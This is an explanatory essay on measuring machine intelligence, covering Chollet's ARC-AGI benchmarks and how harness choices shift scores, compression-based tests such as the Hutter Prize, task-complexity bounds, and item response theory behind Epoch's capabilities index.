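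Chollet planned to test his formula by using people's performance to estimate how difficult each puzzle is, then comparing those estimates with an approximation of the formula. A low correlation would count against the formula. The ARC Prize Foundation has since collected much of the human data this test needs. It tried ARC-AGI-2 on more than 400 untrained people, who needed about 300 seconds for an average puzzle, compared with about 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1.

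Solvers that write explicit programs could help approximate GD for comparison with human solving time. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which several agents write and test programs that transform the grids, and another agent revises their answers. The length of a working program gives an upper bound on K(Sol), the complexity of the solution. But an estimate of GD based only on upper bounds could be too high or too low. Human solving time may also depend more on the length of the search than on the length of the rule, in which case it could correlate poorly with GD even if the approximation were good.

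### From 20% to 91% on the puzzles

The first ARC competition, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winner solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute force, trying combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. In 2024 the prize-winning entry reached 53.5%. Its main technique was test-time training, which adjusts a neural network's weights using each puzzle's examples before the network answers.

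In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. Chollet called this a surprising and important step, since OpenAI's earlier models had taken four years to get from 0% to 5% (quoted in Willison, 2024). He also noted that o3 had been trained on the public puzzles.

ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids but required more steps of reasoning, and scores fell for a while. The 2025 competition winner, a team from NVIDIA, solved 24.03% of the puzzles with a 4-billion-parameter model, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) puts the cost at $0.20 per puzzle. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen won a year later with 91.25% on the private puzzles, and that four teams passed the 85% target. The competition systems ran offline with limited computing power. The best commercial model in ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-6.2, scores 95.8%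 on ARC-AGI-2 and 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

Some of this progress came from giving models more prior knowledge. The NVIDIA team generated synthetic puzzles for training. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that the leading commercial models may have benefited similarly, whether or not their developers intended it. A developer can ask a model to invent puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the successful reasoning. After millions of such puzzles, little in the hidden set would be truly unfamiliar. Chollet had avoided writing a puzzle generator that developers could exploit, but they can now use capable language models to generate puzzles.

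The paper's evidence comes from a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC puzzles reach a model as grids of numbers, and the instructions mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as in ARC's colour code. This shows that the model had seen ARC material in training. It is much weaker evidence that the model trained on millions of similar puzzles, because Chollet's puzzles and their colour code had been public since 2019. Either way, part of the solution was in the model's initial state, and the ARC score does not subtract it.

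### Counting actions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces passive questions with small games, a change Hernández-Orallo also suggested for the C-test. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and the first is easy enough that a random player sometimes finishes it. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Nothing moves until the player acts, so reflexes don't matter.

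The score depends on how many actions a player needs the first time it meets a game. For each level it is

(human actions / AI actions)²

If people need 10 actions to finish a level, an AI that needs 20 scores 25% on it, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. A cap limits the credit for using fewer actions than people, so a system can't make up for failing many levels by finishing a few in very few actions. Later levels count for more than earlier ones, which reduces the tutorial's influence on the score.

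Squaring makes low scores hard to interpret. A score of 1% could come from a system that finished every level with ten times as many actions as people, or from one that failed nearly everything but did well on a few easy levels. The foundation reports that people can solve 100% of the games, but according to a passage from its report reposted on Elektrine, a game qualified if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's gameplay logs that the average tester would have scored 48%. If that tester finished every level, 48% would correspond to about 1.4 times the reference number of actions. A system that scores 100% therefore does better than an average person.

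An action count comes closer to Chollet's E than three fixed examples did, because it varies with the learner. In his formula, information that a system fails to absorb counts again at the next step, and a slow learner likewise needs more actions in the games. But E counts only the bits that bear on the solution, while the action count includes every action equally, even those that reveal nothing.

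The *ARC-AGI-3* paper presents action efficiency as a single measure of data, time, computing and risk, but the measure doesn't really cover computing. Reasoning steps and tool calls that leave the game unchanged don't count as actions, so a system can think for an hour to save one move. Chollet's formula also ignores computing. ARC Prize publishes the cost of each run alongside its score.

### A test of novelty based on program length

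The designers used program length in one place, to check that games were different enough from each other. They considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. This is a practical version of asking how much the complexity of one solution falls when the other is given.

The threshold is lenient. Suppose two games each have a 1,000-line solution and the solutions share 800 lines. A joint program would need about 1,200 lines, 40% fewer than the separate total of 2,000. The games would pass as distinct, even though a player who had mastered one would know most of the other. With the shortest possible programs, only games with practically the same solution would fail. A joint program also solves each game alone, so it can't be shorter than the longer separate program, which is at least half of the total. The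 test is stricter when the separate programs are longer than necessary, because a joint program can then save lines by being better written.

The designers also ran random players for up to a million steps to make sure that no player could finish a level after the tutorial by luck alone. This excludes games that need no learning, but it doesn't show how much a game differs from what a model has already learned in training.

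### How GPT-6 Astra got two scores

When ARC-AGI-3 appeared, every leading model scored below 1%. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. OpenAI's engineers found GPT-5.6 Sol's low score puzzling because the model had finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed*. They concluded that much of the problem was in the harness, the software that connected the model to the games.

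The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some short notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, which is about 42 frames at one character per cell.

OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the model's reasoning and replacing deletion with compaction, which summarises a long conversation so that it can continue. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI pointed out that its own products use the new settings.

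The Decoder's news report *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. The comparison is doubtful because the two figures seem to come from different games. In the original harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games but 7.8% in the official results. If its new score fell in the same proportion, it would be about 22%.

ARC Prize kept its harness plain partly because a developer can build knowledge of a game into a harness, which makes the result weak evidence about the model. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-made harness, scored 97.1% on a game the harness's makers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. A minimal harness also makes a model's weaknesses easier to see.

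In his reply to OpenAI, Chollet conceded that developers could use settings they had not made for ARC-AGI-3, provided that every customer could use them too and that the settings and the cost were reported. He accepted that different settings for different companies created "a potential parity issue". ARC Prize now reports results under two conditions. In the Standard harness, every model gets the same minimal interface and can carry forward notes that it selects. In the Provider Adapter harness, a model uses its own developer's tools for managing memory, which may preserve reasoning that outsiders can't read.

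The gap between the two harnesses became conspicuous with GPT-6 Astra in September. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, for about $26,000, and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, for about $19,000. Headlines compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that those two results came from different harnesses. The Standard harness gives a fairer comparison, 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still an eightfold rise in two months.

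Faisal reports both scores for some later models.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The adapter figure for Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's results table. The harness isn't listed there, but the table's scores for the other three models match their adapter scores. In the separate competition, systems run offline on limited hardware. The December winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%, so nobody won the $700,000 grand prize, which required 100%.

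### What counts as the system?

Constantin's headline attributes Astra's score to the harness rather than the model. Chollet's definition doesn't allow that division, because a system learns by updating an internal state after each step, and the harness determines how much of that state survives to the next move. Astra with its memory and Astra without it are therefore two different learners that share the same weights, and each score is correct for its own learner.

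The harness with memory seems to me better for comparing models with people, because the human testers remembered their earlier moves. A person who forgot every plan after each key press would also do badly. The Standard harness is still useful because it measures how well a model decides what to write down.

However, giving every model the same harness doesn't make the test neutral. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by about 11 points in the Standard harness and trails it by about 2 in the other. The ranking depends on the harness, much as a universal intelligence score depends on the reference machine. Testers can at least publish their choice of harness and repeat it, and both conditions use the same games.

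Constantin reports that Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none". With that setting there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so most of the gain probably came from keeping a better record of the game itself. Faisal describes a related approach in a winning paper from the 2026 competition, in which Alexis Fox and colleagues gave a model the complete history of what it had seen and done and let it search that history with code.

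Frieder's competition entry is a harder case because so much of it is engineering. Its agents test guesses about a game in short bursts of actions and save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files. Frieder credits the result to many complementary choices rather than any single component. In Chollet's terms, those choices are part of the system's initial state, so any that help with the games add to P. The system doesn't train its weights on the test games, but one submission in each track used weights already improved by reinforcement learning.

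Chollet's condition that settings should not be made for ARC-AGI-3 limits what a harness can contribute to P, but no similar condition applies to the model's weights. A developer could train a model on thousands of small grid games and still use a general harness. The hidden games protect against this only to the extent that they differ from the games a developer can invent.

### Reading a perfect score

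The *ARC-AGI-3* paper defined beating the test in advance as matching human action efficiency, on average, on private games the system has never seen. GPT-6.2 Astra has done this in the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize also found that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. These results are strong evidence that the best systems can learn an unfamiliar game of this kind from about as little interaction as people need, which is the ability Chollet wanted a test to examine.

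The ARC tests don't measure P or GD, so they can't give the value of Chollet's formula. Suppose a person and a model both finish a game in 50 actions and get the full score, and those actions supply 10% of the solution in each case, so E is 0.1. If the person started with 30% of the solution and GD was 0.6, the formula gives 0.6 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 1.5. If the model started with 80% and GD was 0.1, it gives 0.1 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 0.11. The ARC score is 100% for both. Chollet recommended comparing only systems with similar priors, and a person and a language model have very different priors.

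*ARC-AGI-3* argued in April 2026 that the reasoning of language models is tied to the domains their training covers, while human reasoning is not. By November, several models had scored above 97% on games designed to be new to them. Perhaps their reasoning now extends well beyond their training, or perhaps their training now covers games like these. ARC Prize reported that one model, Astra, represented each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state and plan moves. This favours the first explanation, because it looks more like modelling a new game than recalling an old one. But training on many similar games could also have taught Astra to do this, and separating the two explanations would require an estimate of what Astra had learned beforehand, which the ARC tests don't provide.

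ARC scores from different years aren't on a single scale either. The foundation aims to measure the remaining gap between AI and people, so it replaces each test as AI systems catch up. It will not use ARC-AGI-2 in another official competition, and Faisal reports that it plans to release ARC-AGI-4, a test of inventing new ideas, in early 2027. Chollet's formula averages over a fixed range of tasks that the evaluator states in advance, whereas each new version of ARC shifts the range towards tasks that people still do more efficiently than machines.

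## Can compression be measured instead?

The ARC tests measure how well a system solves unfamiliar puzzles, but not how much of the solution it started with. Measuring how far a system can compress data would use Kolmogorov complexity more directly, because compressing data means finding regularities in it. File sizes are easy to check, and each smaller file gives a tighter upper bound on the complexity of its contents.

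### An addition to the Turing test

In Alan Turing's 1950 test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Ned Block's imaginary machine with its gigantic table of answers would pass. Dowe and Hajek (1997), in *A computational extension to the Turing Test*, proposed also requiring the machine to have a compressed representation of the subjects it discusses. The 1998 version of their paper has the word "non-behavioural" in its title because this requirement concerns what the machine contains.

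This excludes Block's table by a wide margin. If the judge could make any of 1,000 remarks at each turn, a table for a ten-turn conversation would need 1,000^10, or 10^30, replies. A program that composes its replies might take up ten gigabytes, or 10^10 bytes.

The requirement is harder to apply to a real system, which may have memorised some answers and use a general method for others. An examiner can't separate the two from the system's total size. Nobody can check whether a person meets the requirement either, because there is no known way to count the bits in a person's knowledge.

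Mahoney (1999), in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a test that needs neither a judge nor a look inside the machine. It scores a program by how small it can make a standard collection of text. Mahoney reasoned that a machine can win Turing's game by giving the replies a judge expects from a person, even if people reply differently, but that perfect compression requires the actual probabilities of what people write. For example, his *Large Text Compression Benchmark* points out that "recognize speech" is much more likely than "reckon eyes peach", although the two sound almost the same.

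Mahoney concluded that optimal text compression is harder than passing Turing's test, but this applies only to an ideal compressor. A program halfway between an ordinary compressor and the ideal may still be unable to hold a conversation.

### From predictions to file size

Any model that gives probabilities for the next word can compress text with a method called arithmetic coding. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next words in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part for the word that actually comes next, divides that part the same way for the following word, and continues to the end of the text. Any number in the final interval identifies the whole text, because a decoder with the same model can repeat the divisions and see which part contains the number at each step.

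Suppose a model gives the three words of a short message probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The final interval has a width of 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/64, and about 6 binary digits are enough to pick it out. Each word contributes minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability:

code length = −log₂(1/2) − log₂(1/4) − log₂(1/8) = 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits

A poorer model that gave each word a probability of 1/16 would need 12 bits to encode three words. A model saves one bit whenever it doubles the probability of the word that comes next (He, 2026, *tufazip*). For long texts, arithmetic coding gets within a couple of bits of the theoretical total (Greene, 2026, *Compression and Intelligence*).

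Developers pretrain a language model by adjusting it to reduce the average code length of a huge body of text, which trains it to compress. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), Delétang and colleagues worked out this connection in 2023 and showed experimentally that such models can serve as general-purpose compressors.

One can also turn a compressor into a predictor, for example by adding each possible next word to a text and choosing the word that gives the smallest file. This conversion is less exact than the reverse. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) describes Delétang and colleagues' method as heuristic and begins a formal study of the connection.

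### The Hutter Prize

Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, has offered a cash prize for text compression since 2006. Contestants now have to compress enwik9, the first billion bytes of a Wikipedia snapshot, so that a program can restore it exactly. An entry must beat the record by at least 1%, and each percent of improvement earns €5,000. Programs may use one processor core, no graphics processors, less than 10 gigabytes of memory and at most about 50 hours of running time.

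Hutter supports his claim that the contest rewards understanding with examples such as a Wikipedia sentence about markup languages with twelve words missing, where each correct guess would save bits. In the Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, a list of questions and answers, he explains that someone who doesn't know English could guess that two of the gaps repeat names from earlier in the sentence. An English speaker could fill in several more, such as the number "two" before a list of two items. Only someone who knew the subject would be likely to think of the language SGML.

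The size of the decompressor counts toward the score. Without this rule, a contestant could submit an empty archive and a one-gigabyte program that prints enwik9, and claim a compressed size of zero. The rule also lets Hutter avoid using secret test data, which might leak.

He considered penalizing running time, as Levin's Kt does. But the penalty for a program that ran for 30 days would be only 21 bits (less than three bytes) larger than for one that ran for a second, so he set fixed limits on time and memory.

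In June 2026, the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* listed a record of 110,793,128 bytes, set in September 2024 by Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll with the program fx2-cmix. *Begin 30 Day Comment Period On Kaido Orav's fx2-cmix* (Bowery, 2024) divides this total into a 441,463-byte program and a 110,351,665-byte archive. The next winner has to get below 109,685,197 bytes.

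The record may not last long. In August, *Semi-automated Judging Assistant* (Bowery, 2026) reported that the rate of entries had risen thirtyfold. One of the new entries, *cmix-obias*, includes 23,002 bytes of pretrained neural-network weights, which improve the score only if they shorten the archive by more than their own size.

The enwik9 record is 0.89 bits per byte, and most characters take one byte. In Moscow, the best guesser of literary texts scored 0.9 to 1.1 bits per character. The comparison favors the program, because about a quarter of enwik9 is tables, links and other markup. Hutter cites Claude Shannon's lowest estimate for human readers, 0.6 bits per character. At that rate, enwik9 would shrink to 75 megabytes.

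### Do better compressors get better test scores?

In 2024, Huang and colleagues compared how well language models compress text with how well they do on tests of knowledge, common sense, coding and mathematical reasoning. *Beyond the Black Box* reports that they found a strong linear relationship between the two. This would make testing easier, because a compression score requires only a text that the model hasn't seen, without questions or an answer key.

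The relationship doesn't show that compression produces the other abilities. Larger models trained on more text usually do better at both, so size and data could explain much of the relationship. The test scores are also a proxy for intelligence, so the study compared one proxy with another.

*Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) qualified the finding. It argues that earlier studies were wrong to treat code like ordinary language, since code has strict syntax and explicit structures such as functions and classes. It finds that the relationship between compression and ability is closer to logarithmic than linear for code, so saving the same number of bits doesn't always go with the same gain in ability.

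Two other papers studied compression inside the model rather than compression of text. *Compression Hacking* (2025) compares how compressed a model's internal representations are with the model's general ability. The correlation was 0.445 across models of different designs, but between 0.829 and 1 within three families of similar models. The measure also correlated at 0.935 with model size, which suggests that it mainly reflected size. A corrected version correlated with general ability at 0.917 across designs.

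*From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compares how language models and people group concepts. By its measure, the models balance compressing concepts and preserving their meaning better than people do. Yet models with a better balance did not score higher on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge. The paper suggests that human categories look inefficient because they serve flexible generalization and causal reasoning more than compression. Huang and colleagues measured something else, so neither paper contradicts them, but together they show that "compression" can refer to quantities that behave very differently.

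*Information Capacity* (2025) accepts the link between compression and intelligence and divides the bytes a model saves by the computation it uses. Within a series of models, this ratio falls as the models get larger. Larger models usually compress better, so ranking models by this ratio can nearly reverse their ranking by bytes saved.

Compression scores may also not reflect the effects of training on worked solutions and preferred answers after pretraining. This training can greatly raise test scores without making a model any better at predicting ordinary text.

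### Does the model's own size count?

The Hutter Prize counts the size of the decompressor, while studies of language models usually leave out the size of the model. The choice can reverse the result. Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, gives the inequality behind the prize's rule. For any computable model P,

K(x) ≤ K(P) − log₂ P(x)

apart from a small error. One way to describe a text is to describe the model and then use the model to encode the text. Without the term K(P), the code length gives an upper bound only on K(x|P), the complexity of the text for someone who already has the model.

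Suppose a half-megabyte program compresses text to 0.9 bits per byte, while a 14-gigabyte language model compresses it to 0.7. These rates are invented, but 14 gigabytes is the size of a model with seven billion parameters stored in two bytes each.

| Amount of text | Small program, total | Language model, total | Language model, without its own size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte | 0.113 gigabytes | 14.1 gigabytes | 0.0875 gigabytes |
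| 560 gigabytes | 63 gigabytes | 63 gigabytes | 49 gigabytes |
| 10,000 gigabytes | 1,125 gigabytes | 889 gigabytes | 875 gigabytes |

On one gigabyte of text, the language model compresses better if its own size isn't counted, but worse by a factor of more than 100 if it is. With its size counted, it breaks even at 560 gigabytes of text.

*Towards a Better Hutter Prize* argues that the rule of counting a model's size, though elegant, now excludes the large models that have advanced AI. By its calculation, a model that is one terabyte larger than its rival and saves 0.01 bits per byte breaks even only after about 800 terabytes of text. Without the rule, a model could win by memorising the text, so the essay proposes testing on text that doesn't exist yet. Contestants would submit their models, and the organisers would score how well the models predicted the next month's or year's changes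 to Wikipedia within a fixed limit on computation. Every contestant would also receive the current champion's predictions, so only information that the champion lacked would count.

OpenAI's contest Parameter Golf capped the size of entries instead of adding it to the score. According to *What Parameter Golf taught us*, the model's weights and training code together could take up at most 16 megabytes, and training could last at most ten minutes on eight graphics processors. The score was the model's code length on text withheld from training. A cap keeps contestants from storing much of the test text, but someone has to choose it, and a different cap might favour a different design.

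Counting the decompressor's size doesn't exclude large networks if they learn while they compress. The compressor predicts each piece of text, encodes it, then trains on it. The decompressor can repeat the same training because it has already recovered the same text, so the file has to include the instructions for learning but not the resulting weights.

He used this method in tufazip, which compresses enwik9 to 105,388,353 bytes with a network of 163 million parameters. At one byte each, those parameters would take up more space than the whole compressed file. The file instead includes a smaller starting network, trained beforehand and compressed to 4.33 megabytes, or about one bit for each of its parameters.

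In September 2026, tufazip took second place in Mahoney's benchmark, which counts the decompressor's size but doesn't have the prize's hardware limits. Downing (2026) reports in *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* that tufazip needs two powerful Nvidia processors for about a week. By November, a dozen compressors that combine different kinds of predictors could beat it.

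A compressor that learns as it goes comes closer to Chollet's idea of intelligence than a model that has already been trained. Every poor prediction it makes while learning adds to the compressed file, so a slow learner ends up with a larger one. Counting the starting weights in the total size also limits how much knowledge a developer can build in. The match is only partial, because enwik9 is a single kind of data that has been public for years, and the developer can tune the program on it.

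### Bits that have little to do with understanding

Most of the bits in a compressed file may depend on things other than understanding. A detective novel of 500,000 characters that compresses to 0.9 bits per character takes up 450,000 bits. If there are eight equally likely suspects, a reader who works out the murderer before the last chapter saves three bits when the name appears. Solving the mystery shows more understanding than spelling does, but it makes the file less than 0.001% smaller. The next Hutter Prize winner needs to save at least 1.1 million bytes, as much as about three million such insights would save.

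The imbalance is greater for photographs. If random variation from the camera's sensor adds two bits to each pixel, a million-pixel picture contains two million bits of noise. A description of what the picture shows might take 200 bits, or 0.01% as much.

Hutter replies that every contestant has to encode the same noise, so it doesn't affect which one wins. He also notes that a compressor can always reconstruct a corrected text and add a list of errors, and that enwik9 contains few misspellings. This answers the objection about noise, since nobody can save bits on something unpredictable, but it doesn't address predictable but shallow regularities, such as the layout of a web page, on which contestants can save a great deal.

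In the lecture slides *The Hutter Prize*, Fraser (2026) doubts that deep understanding of meaning helps in the contest, because it would add more bits to the program than it saves. Winning programs often exploit the file's formatting and the conventions of English Wikipedia. Fraser notes that nobody knows whether they succeed by learning grammar, meaning or just the formatting.

The changes behind the 2024 record partly support his doubt. The *fx2-cmix* developers list a new article order, a different dictionary transform for words, and simple language processing, which Fraser explains involves steps such as identifying parts of speech and reducing words to their stems. The Hutter Prize rules allow programs that work on this one file and fail on every other, so a new record need not mean a better general compressor.

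Hutter expects that programs that learn rules from the text will eventually beat those with thousands of hand-written rules, and will also compress other texts well. tufazip gives this view some support, since its only predictor is a network that learns. Scoring a program on several new collections of text would show how much of its advantage came from fitting enwik9.

### Solving ARC puzzles by compression

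ARC puzzles are small enough that a solver can search for a short description of each one. *ARC Prize 2025* describes CompressARC, in which Liao and Gu start with a random 76,000-parameter neural network for each puzzle and train it on that puzzle alone. Training shortens the total description of the puzzle, which includes both the information in the network and the errors it leaves. CompressARC takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on one consumer graphics card, and it solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 4% in ARC-AGI-2.

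Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a 2026 program that uses no neural network and searches for the explicit programs that best compress the examples. It varies and selects candidates over many rounds, guided by hand-written pattern detectors based on ARC's list of assumed knowledge. Because the result is a program, a person can read the rule it found.

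AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, using 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle at a cost of about $0.000035. The NVIDIA team that won the 2025 competition with 24.03% spent $0.20 per puzzle, more than 5,000 times as much. Case and Danger compare their result with the 12.64% that earned third place that year, but that score came from the private puzzles, while anyone building a solver can study the public ones. When they combined AlexNot with the NVIDIA system, the combination scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, which suggests that the two systems can solve different puzzles.

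Compression works as a method, with limits. Chollet argued that the shortest program for past cases often fails on new ones, but CompressARC's short descriptions solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles without using any other data. Its priors would be very low in his formula, so that score may represent more efficient learning than a much higher score from a model pretrained on most of the internet. But the 2026 winner solved 91.25% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, far more than either solver managed on that version. Case and Danger headed one part of their paper "Compression Is Not All You Need", and search is another of the three principles in its title.

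An ARC score does not measure compression, because it depends only on the final grid and not on the length of the description behind it. A solver can find a very short description and still give the wrong answer. Comparing solvers by description length would also bring back the problem of the reference machine, because solvers describe puzzles in different ways. CompressARC uses the weights of a network, and AlexNot uses a set of operations that its designers chose.

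### How much information does a model still need?

Instead of asking how well a model compresses text, one can ask how much a developer has to add to a model before it can do a given task. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, published in February, define the complexity of a task T at performance δ, given a model θ, as

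C(T, δ | θ) = min { length of P : the average score of P, with access to θ, is at least δ }

The shortest program may get some answers wrong, as long as its average score reaches δ. Ordinary Kolmogorov complexity doesn't fit such tasks because it measures the information needed to produce a single string exactly. A task may have infinitely many inputs, and 90% accuracy may take far less information than 100%.

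The researchers wanted to test the "superficial alignment hypothesis" that a language model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and later training only brings this knowledge out. They restate it as the claim that many tasks are complex without a pretrained model but simple with one.

C is uncomputable, so they build working programs and measure their lengths, which gives upper bounds. They choose Python as the reference machine and don't count its standard tools for running language models. They construct the programs in three ways:

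- **Prompts.** The program contains instructions or worked examples, which it places in front of each question.
- **Training data.** The program contains a small set of examples and trains the model on them before answering.
- **Adapters.** The program contains a small set of extra weights that change the model's behaviour.

The model compresses the prompts and training examples by arithmetic coding, so the program needs to store only what the model couldn't predict. The researchers plot length against score and discard a program if another is shorter without scoring lower, or scores higher without being longer. Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, training data among those of medium length, and adapters among the longest.

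On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) was enough for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo3 to reach 72.2%. With 151 kilobytes it reached 78.4%, and much longer programs brought no substantial improvement. In English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised the seven-billion-parameter Olmo3's score from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, a measure of agreement with human translations.

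Reaching the best possible score can take far more information. The pretrained SmolLM3, which has three billion parameters, stopped improving on GSM8K only when the programs reached about 6 gigabytes. After its developers trained it further, its best score rose from 58.4% to 82.8%, and lengthening programs beyond about a kilobyte made little difference. This fits the hypothesis that later training makes existing knowledge easier to reach. However, the later training included GSM8K's practice problems, which could explain part of the effect.

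These lengths leave out the work of finding the program. A 545-byte prompt may be the result of many trials, which Levin's Kt would partly count. Every bound also leaves out the size of the model, so the bound would be close to zero for a model that had memorised the answers.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also define the information a model contains about a task as the task's complexity without the model minus its complexity with the model. This is close to Chollet's priors, P, before he divides by the length of the solution. They couldn't estimate it because they would need a short program that solves school mathematics problems written in ordinary English without any pretrained model, and they consider such a program difficult to find.

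## Is uncomputability the reason benchmark designers use proxies?

Uncomputability explains the choices of the few benchmark designers who began with Kolmogorov complexity, but most never considered it. Legg and Veness, who are among the few, write that universal intelligence is difficult to turn into a practical test because it is only asymptotically computable, meaning that estimates can only approach its value. Hernández-Orallo reports that critics usually object that Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable and that it depends on a subjective choice of reference machine.

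### If someone could compute K

If a device could answer any question about program length, Legg and Veness would still need to choose a reference machine, which they treat as a separate "major issue", and decide how many rounds each agent plays. The device would help more with Chollet's formula, because it would give the generalization difficulty of an ARC puzzle a definite value on any chosen machine.

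The device would be useless for many other benchmarks. K applies to objects that can be written as strings, and its extensions apply to tasks with a precise scoring rule. Nobody has defined "harmlessness" or "reasoning" in either form.

Levin published the idea of Kt, a computable alternative to Kolmogorov complexity, in 1973. Yet Hernández-Orallo knows of no tests before SuperARC that were both generated and calibrated using algorithmic information theory, apart from the C-test and interactive relatives such as AIQ. If strict uncomputability had been the main obstacle, Kt should have removed it.

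The amount of computation needed to find an exact Kt may also have discouraged designers, which weakens this argument. But the C-test's designers managed it in 1998 by keeping to short programs, so computation alone seems unlikely to explain why so few people tried.

### Where most benchmarks came from

Modern benchmarking began as a way to compare methods. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) traces it to the Common Task Framework of the 1980s, a response to influential criticism that the field was attracted to would-be theory and neglected actual performance. Researchers who share a data set and a scoring rule can compare their programs without agreeing on what intelligence is.

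Benchmark designers who explain why they use proxies tend to give a reason from psychology. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) write in *Measuring what Matters* that the intelligence of language models "cannot be measured directly", so researchers must develop proxies. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls a model's capability a construct, meaning a theoretical quantity that cannot be measured the way height can.

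Intelligence, as these researchers use the word, has no agreed exact definition, so a faster algorithm would not help. This problem differs from the uncomputability of K, which has an exact definition but no general method for finding its value.

### Inferring difficulty from who succeeds

Psychologists dealt with constructs long before AI researchers did, and their main tool is item response theory (IRT). It allows examiners to compare students who took different exams. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer is

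P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

A student whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance rises to 88% if the student's ability is two units higher and falls to 12% if it is two units lower.

The examiner infers both the abilities and the difficulties from the results. Suppose model A scores 50% on test X and model B scores 88%. B is then two units more able than A. If B scores 50% on a harder test, Y, then Y is two units harder than X, and A should score about 12% if it takes Y. Software estimates all the abilities and difficulties at once by finding the values that best fit the whole table of results. Only the differences between these values affect the predicted scores, so the zero point is arbitrary.

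The method can't rate a question that no model has solved. Suppose twelve models fail a question and the strongest has an ability of 3. A difficulty of 5 would give that model a 12% chance of success, while a difficulty of 10 would give it less than 0.1%. Raising the difficulty always fits the twelve failures better, so no finite value is best. Software can avoid this by assuming that extreme difficulties are unlikely, but the rating then reflects the assumption. A question slightly beyond today's models and one far beyond them would then get the same rating. For the same reason, a model that answers every question correctly has no finite ability.

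With partial credit, even a failed run gives information about a task's difficulty. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research tasks, compares each run with a human solution and records which of the task's measures improved and how close the final score came. If every run fails completely, the results no longer give this information. C-test ONE avoids the problem by rating each question from its rule.

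### Epoch's index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses IRT to combine 41 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its formula treats a whole benchmark as one item and adds a slope, α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(capability − difficulty)))

The slope determines how sharply a benchmark separates models. Epoch's example is a pair of benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4.

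| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A steep benchmark distinguishes similar models well but stops being informative once models improve a little. Epoch fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scale has no maximum, and a value is meaningful only in comparison with others.

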